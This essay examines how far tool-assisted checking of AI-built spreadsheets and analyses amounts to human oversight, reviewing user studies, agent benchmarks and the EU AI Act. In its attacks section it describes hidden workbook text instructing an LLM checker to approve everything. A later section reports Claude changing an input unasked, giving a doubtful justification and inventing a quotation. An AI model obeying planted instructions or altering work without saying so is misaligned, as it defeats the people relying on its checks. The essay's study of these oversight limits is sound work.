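Weighing the effort of checking against its benefit week by week also works badly for rare, expensive mistakes. If the only serious error in five years is a payroll budget that is double what it should be, the person checking will waste their time almost every week. An employer who wants to catch that error will have to require the check.

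## How far tool-assisted checking serves as human oversight

An employer who requires checks is counting on people to stop an AI's errors before they do harm, which is a form of human oversight. Gordon and colleagues claim only that co-audit may help against security attacks and problems of privacy and fairness by "facilitating human oversight of the generated content for possible harms". For example, a tool that listed every personal detail in a generated report could help the user remove an employee's home address before sending it out. The claim covers content that a person checks before using it, and overseeing an AI system can involve much more than that.

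### What the cycle leaves out

In the prompt-response-audit cycle, one user judges one response against her own intent. This works as oversight only if the intent is sound. If a manager asks for a forecast that hides a loss from the board, one that hides it well contains no mistake in the paper's sense. A good checking tool would help her improve it, and someone else would have to catch the deception.

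Checking one response at a time can also miss a pattern across responses. Suppose a copilot overstates sales growth by two percentage points in every department's forecast. Each department head sees a slightly high forecast, and only someone who compared forty forecasts with later sales would notice the bias. Co-audit leaves that kind of investigation to algorithmic audits and benchmarks.

Gordon and colleagues treat an AI's errors as having no motive, but errors can escape notice even with no motive behind them. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters who can't tell a correct forecast from a wrong one may prefer whichever looks more professional, and training then rewards looking professional. The errors that survive will tend to be ones people miss. A checker reassured by neat formatting and a confident explanation will probably miss them too, and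 a tool that only displays the model's explanation more clearly could make this worse.

### Trusting the checking tool too much or too little

Gordon and colleagues also list several risks of co-audit itself, which came out of their May 2023 workshop, and ask other researchers to test whether the risks are real and the proposed remedies work. They expect people to rely too much on a checking tool if it behaves like a person, or if its users don't know which errors it can find and how accurate it is. They suggest that the tool express uncertainty in words and state the assumptions behind its checks.

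A 2021 experiment had already shown how strong over-reliance can be. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues asked 59 people to find the faulty formulas in a project budget from the energy company Enron. The sheet had 50 formulas and nine faults, eight of which the researchers had planted. Some participants had SmellChecker, an Excel add-in that uses machine learning to highlight suspicious formulas. The researchers set it up to highlight four of the nine faults and no correct formulas.

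Everyone with the tool received a manual with a warning that the tool might miss faults. One group also saw two warnings in the tool itself. They had to tick a box about its limits before they started, and they saw a reminder of those limits when they clicked "Finish".

| Group | Faults found, out of 9 (average) | Correct formulas marked as faulty (average) | Minutes taken (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
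| No tool (20 people) | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.28 |
| Tool (20 people) | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.39 |
| Tool with warnings (19 people) | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.85 |

The 20 people who had the tool without the extra warnings found fewer faults than people who had no tool. Together they marked only nine cells that the tool had not highlighted, so they added almost nothing to its report. They also tended to agree that the tool had helped them find all the faulty cells. A caveat in the manual made no visible difference.

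People who saw warnings inside the tool found about two more faults than the other tool users and spent over four minutes longer. They also found more faults than people without a tool, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups took about the same time. In effect, the warnings got people to check as carefully as they would have without the tool, and any benefit the tool added was small. The tool might help more in normal use, because Mukhtar and colleagues deliberately planted faults that it would miss.

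Gordon and colleagues also worry about under-reliance. People may neglect a useful tool because it gives them too much to verify or because they don't trust it. Gordon and colleagues recommend that a tool fit into the user's work without interrupting it, and that it prompt the user for very specific input when a correction is needed. To earn trust, it should show its reasoning, how any fix affects later steps, and which kinds of error it covers.

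These two risks trade off, because the warnings that reduce over-reliance also make a tool more tiresome. In the SmellChecker experiment, false alarms rose from almost none to about three per person, and at work each one would take up somebody's time. Inexperience may explain some of the rise, since among participants with more than a year of Excel experience, those who saw the warnings raised no more false alarms than those without the tool. Mukhtar and colleagues add that frequent prompts would eventually annoy people. Even in this short task, 43% of the people who saw the final message did not go back to the sheet, though some may have been satisfied with their work.

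The warnings said only that the tool detects "certain types of faults". People would know better where to look if the warnings named a type of fault the tool misses, such as a total that leaves out a row. Such warnings would be closer to what Gordon and colleagues propose, but the experiment did not include them.

### When people don't know what to look for

A warning can make people look again without helping them recognise a mistake. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience of programming or data science, under conditions that favoured careful checking. Each participant read eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, had written the code for each analysis and described the methods and results in plain English. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions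 where they did not match the code.

Every task included a note that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing any flaws. The three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

The ten participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI was supposed to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000, which five of the ten noticed. In another, most did not object that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although holidays matter a great deal in marketing. Participants generally noticed faulty reasoning more often than omissions.

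Virk and Liu suspected that readers had trouble picking out the AI's decisions from a paragraph and couldn't think of alternatives, so they tried two changes in a second survey of 18 people. Each person judged four analyses set out as separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step.

Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis as plain steps noticed that it tested only one price. Only four of nine did when the steps came with alternatives. The alternatives were technical and may have distracted people from a simple flaw. But on four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they had alternatives, even though the alternatives did not point to those flaws. Seeing other options may have encouraged people to think harder, but with nine people per version, it is too early to say.

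Virk and Liu conclude that business professionals cannot reliably check such analyses on their own. Their participants had only a written description to work from, and some asked for charts or concrete figures. But more information may not be enough, since ColDeco's users could inspect actual rows of data and still diagnosed fewer than half of the faulty programs correctly. A newer model would make fewer mistakes than Llama did, but people would be no better at catching those that remained.

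### Attacks, blame and lost skills

A checking tool also gives attackers a new target. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who knows what the tool checks can design an attack that evades it. For example, if the tool flags formulas that differ from their neighbours, an attacker can alter the whole column. If it uses a language model to judge the workbook, hidden text in the workbook might instruct the model to approve everything. An attacker who takes over the tool gains access to whatever it reads, which could include salaries and bank details.

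Gordon and colleagues recommend established security practices, such as giving the tool only the permissions it needs, and call for research on attacks specific to co-audit. A spreadsheet checker could be allowed to read a workbook but not to change it or send it anywhere.

Responsibility for errors is harder to deal with. Suppose a tool reports no problems in the doubled payroll forecast, and the manager sends it to the board. The manager, the copilot's maker and the tool's maker could all blame one another. Gordon and colleagues foresee this confusion, and fear that people will hand over more of the reviewing as AI improves. To address such long-term harms, they propose letting users turn a tool on or off and adjust how strict it is, how much it reports and in what form. These settings don't determine who is responsible for an error, though they may make the tool more pleasant to use. An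 employer could assign that responsibility by naming the person who signs off each forecast and giving that person time to check it.

An off switch also wouldn't help someone who never learned to work without the tool. Gordon and colleagues worry that people will lose the ability to judge whether a result is right. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, raise the same problem in teaching. Their business school uses spreadsheet modelling to teach students to think like analysts, and they write that "Claude just ate our core course." Judging an AI's spreadsheet takes expertise, which people have so far acquired by struggling to build spreadsheets themselves. Grossman and Hsu did not measure any loss of skill, and they leave open how future experts will learn.

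### When an agent builds the whole workbook

The Excel add-ins of 2023 gave people one new column to check. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, presented in 2025 and posted in April 2026) tested whether Excel AI, an extension of ChatGPT, could build complete small spreadsheets. Excel AI did well on seven of eight very short problems, such as the cost of buying apples every day for a month. On a one-paragraph problem about pricing a wall, one attempt produced a perfect spreadsheet, but another produced a file that Excel had to repair, with some formulas wrong and others missing. The researchers judged such tools too unreliable for professional use.

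By spring 2026, this verdict was out of date. Grossman and Hsu gave Claude for Excel, Anthropic's add-in, five business problems of 130 to 1,420 words. The smallest of three Claude models sometimes made glaring errors, but the larger ones built correct spreadsheet models. Claude took minutes on the hardest problem, about a power company, which had taken Grossman half a day.

In the same case, however, Claude changed one of the input values without being asked, which affected only the sixth significant digit of the answer. When the researchers asked about the change, Claude replied that the new value made the calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in this kind of calculation, does not believe the explanation but says that disproving it would probably take another paper. A beginner might well have accepted it and felt better informed. Claude also answered an unrelated question with a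 quotation, attributed to a news site, that turned out to be invented.

Grossman and Hsu could tell that the spreadsheets were correct by comparing them with correct ones they already had. Someone who asks an agent for a new model usually can't do this. Testing the spreadsheet requires known answers, which rarely exist for a new problem, and reading the formulas takes time and skill. Grossman and colleagues call this the "problem of confidence". Grossman and Hsu therefore expect large gains for experienced analysts, even after the time spent checking, but doubt that the tool is of much value to beginners who cannot judge its output.

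*MBABench-2.0* reports that agents keep including dedicated check rows in their workbooks even on hard tasks. These rows can reveal that two parts of a workbook disagree. But a row that checks whether twelve months of payroll add up to the annual total would also pass with the doubled payroll. *MBABench-2.0* warns that a false "all clear" is worse for a client than no feedback.

### Checking while the agent works

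Another approach is to check each part before the agent builds on it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (April 2026) describes Pista, an experimental Excel add-in that works this way. Pista first shows its plan and a list of decisions the user may want to change, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

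At each pause, the user can see the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, along with an explanation. She can ask about the step or request a change. If later steps depend on the change, Pista redoes them as a separate branch and keeps the original so she can compare the two.

In the payroll forecast, Pista would pause after the agent wrote the formula for salary payments. The manager would see a full month's salary going out on each pay date before that figure became part of the year's totals, but she would still have to notice that it was wrong.

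The researchers first tried a simpler prototype with eight people, who used it to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. The participants liked following the steps, but five hesitated to make changes because they couldn't predict what would happen later. The researchers added the branches for this reason.

In the main study, 16 people did one task with Pista and a similar one with a plain agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

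| Average result | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People who used Pista understood more of what the agent had done and could correct it with shorter instructions. The differences in the explanations and in prompt length were statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. But the finished work was hardly better, and with either agent it met only about half of the requirements. Greater trust can also lead to over-reliance. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

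The researchers argue that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that improving review afterwards will not achieve it. Their study cannot establish this because it did not test improved review. People using the plain agent got a short summary and the finished sheet. A fairer test would give a third group the finished workbook with good checking tools and count the faults each group missed.

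Defenders of co-audit could also reply that Pista is an example of it, because each pause is a prompt-response-audit cycle for a single step. On this view, Pista changes when people check and how much they check at once. That is still valuable, since an error is easier to see and fix before other steps depend on it.

Checking in small steps, however, can miss omissions. If the agent leaves payroll taxes out of the forecast, there is no tax step at which to pause. The list of decisions at the start might prompt the manager to ask about taxes. Otherwise, the manager would have to look at the whole forecast to see what was missing, and Virk and Liu's participants were poor at noticing omissions.

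Pausing also takes more time as the work grows. At two minutes per pause, 20 pauses take 40 minutes and 200 take almost seven hours. The Pista paper cautions that taking part must not become so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Its tasks were short enough to finish in 15 minutes, so the study could not show how long people keep reading each step before they start clicking through without reading.

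### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on them too much (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of that bias, a system's design and the context in which people use it.
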